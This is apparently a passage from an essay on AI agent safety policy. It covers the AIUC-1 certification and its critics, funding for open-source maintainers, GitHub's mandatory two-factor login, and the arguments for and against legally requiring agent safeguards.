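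AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1, covers the vendor's agent. It has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and data privacy, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. An auditor examines the evidence once a year, and AIUC repeats technical tests every quarter. The quarterly tests are an advantage because an agent's model and tools can change several times between annual audits.

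ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get an insurance policy based on AIUC-1 certification. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the policy covers the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, and certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. LRQA, an auditing company that works with AIUC-1, also names UiPath and Intercom as early adopters. An agent that resisted 99% of 5,000 attacks would still have failed 50 times, so the number of attacks is hard to interpret without knowing how many succeeded and how the agent was configured at the time.

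Buyers can now look for vendors with an AIUC-1 certificate in a public registry. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies already in its STAR registry, where cloud providers publish evidence about their security, could add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. However, the mark alone doesn't show which agent the audit covered.

Zeltser, a security executive, considers the certificate useful evidence but points to three weaknesses:

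- **Scope:** AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit will cover. A company could certify a simple help-desk agent and sell a more powerful one beside it.
- **Choice of auditor:** Vendors choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business and may not want a reputation for being strict.
- **Conflicts of interest:** AIUC writes the framework, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance.

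Zeltser compares the last of these with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if they certified dangerous agents and then had to pay the claims. This answer is reasonable if AIUC bears a large share of the losses, but weaker if other insurers carry most of the risk or if AIUC earns much more from certificates than from insurance. It also doesn't address harm for which nobody can make a claim.

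A certified vendor can use an open-source gate, but its certificate doesn't cover other companies that use the same gate. If the email company installs the gate with its own policy, an auditor would have to start the audit again. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results.

### Who pays the maintainers

These incentives mostly affect companies that run or sell agents. If the incentives work, more companies will depend on the same open-source tools, and the tools' maintainers will get more questions, bug reports and urgent requests, but not necessarily more money.

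In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library that let attackers read passwords and secret keys from the memory of web servers. It affected roughly half a million websites. OpenSSL protected a large part of the world's online shopping and banking, but it had one full-time developer and had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations.

Within weeks, the Linux Foundation had persuaded Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies to promise about $3.9 million over three years to a new fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. This clearly helped OpenSSL, but companies paid only after a disaster, and the money went to projects they already knew were important. Volunteers were still maintaining Log4j, a logging library used in a huge number of Java programs, when a serious flaw in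 it came to light in December 2021.

The latest attempt is Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June. Its 19 founding members or partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have committed money and engineers. Akrites will pass fixes to a project's maintainers and act as "maintainer of last resort" for important packages that have no active maintainer.

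The need is urgent because AI now finds flaws much faster than people repair them. Varun Badhwar, head of the security company Endor Labs, said people had fixed fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed flaws found in recent months. Endor Labs sells help with this problem, but its figure is plausible. JPMorgan Chase's security chief, Pat Opet, wanted Akrites to measure how many systems have installed a fix rather than how many fixes it has published. This is a good standard for safety tools too, because a repaired gate doesn't protect anyone still running the old version.

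Akrites could have helped with an abandoned tool like LLM Guard, but its mission is to protect software that banks, hospitals and power grids depend on, and a gate with a few thousand users may not qualify. A company that relies on a small gate would be wise to pay for some of its maintenance directly. In the example above, ten companies could hire the missing maintainer for $10,000 each, although each would prefer the other nine to pay.

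### What compulsory two-factor login achieved

GitHub's experience with two-factor login suggests how much requiring a safety measure can increase its use. Two-factor login asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. GitHub had offered it since 2013, but by May 2022 only about 16.5% of active users had turned it on. GitHub then announced that everyone who contributed code would have to use it by the end of 2023. By spring 2024, nearly 95% of the contributors who had received the requirement in 2023 had enrolled.

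The two percentages describe different groups. GitHub started with people whose accounts mattered most, such as those who published packages, and they may have been more willing than the average user to adopt two-factor login. GitHub also reported that use among all active contributors had risen by 54%, which is a much smaller change. Still, most people had not turned it on after nine years in which it was voluntary, and nearly everyone given a deadline did. PyPI then required two-factor login for all its users from January 2024.

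The requirement didn't end account theft. In September 2025, an attacker sent a fake security email to a maintainer of popular npm packages and obtained the maintainer's password and two-factor code. The attacker then published malicious versions of 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. High enrolment was an achievement, but it doesn't show how much harm the safeguard prevented.

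Agent safety is harder to make mandatory than two-factor login. GitHub can check at every login that a person's second factor is on, but checking that a gate is on doesn't show that its policy blocks anything. Two-factor login takes most people a few minutes to set up and needs no knowledge of their business, whereas a useful gate needs a supplier list and someone to maintain it. GitHub could also lock people out of a site they needed, but no single company controls the places where agents run.

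The comparison fits sandboxes better. A cloud provider could require every agent to run in a sandbox and check this automatically. Customers who disliked the requirement could move their agents elsewhere, so it would work best if several large providers introduced it at about the same time.

### Objections to making safety compulsory

Many security specialists worry that rules encourage box-ticking. If a law or contract requires only that a company have a gate, the cheapest way to comply is to install one that never blocks anything. Certificates can have the same weakness. Zeltser warns that in AIUC-1's safety and society categories, documents alone can satisfy some requirements that depend on judgement. The best remedy is to require results that are hard to fake, such as blocking a forbidden call that an outsider chooses on the day of the test. This costs more than reading documents, so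 a regulator might test a random sample of companies. Even a weak requirement helps if it gets the tool installed, because tightening a policy is easier than starting from nothing. But it does harm if managers treat the certificate as proof of safety and give the agent more freedom.

Compulsory rules can also burden small developers. An audit that costs $20,000 a year takes 10% of revenue at a company that earns $200,000, but only 0.02% at one that earns $100 million. A volunteer who maintains a free gate has no revenue and could delete the project. The Cyber Resilience Act deals with this fairly well, because it puts most duties on companies that sell products and few or none on people who give code away. Exemptions for small companies that run agents are harder to defend. A three-person company's agent can steal as much data as a bank's, and in the weakest-link case attackers may choose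 the exempt company. Ready-made policies and strict platform defaults would help such companies more than an exemption, because they reduce the cost without removing the protection.

The hardest objection to answer is that the methods are too immature to write into law. Agent safety tools change their interfaces within months, and nobody has established which combination of them works best. A law that required a particular kind of classifier could force companies to keep paying for it after a better method had appeared. The EU's postponement supports this objection, since it happened partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready.

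Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by requiring outcomes and letting companies choose the methods. A rule could require companies to be able to stop an agent, keep records of its actions and show that it can't reach systems outside its task. These requirements would still make sense if today's gates disappeared. They are also vague, so companies would need standards or court decisions to know how much is enough, and courts usually rule only after someone has been harmed. Incident reporting and access for independent testers are safer places to start, because lawmakers can require both without choosing a method, and both would produce evidence about which methods should become compulsory.
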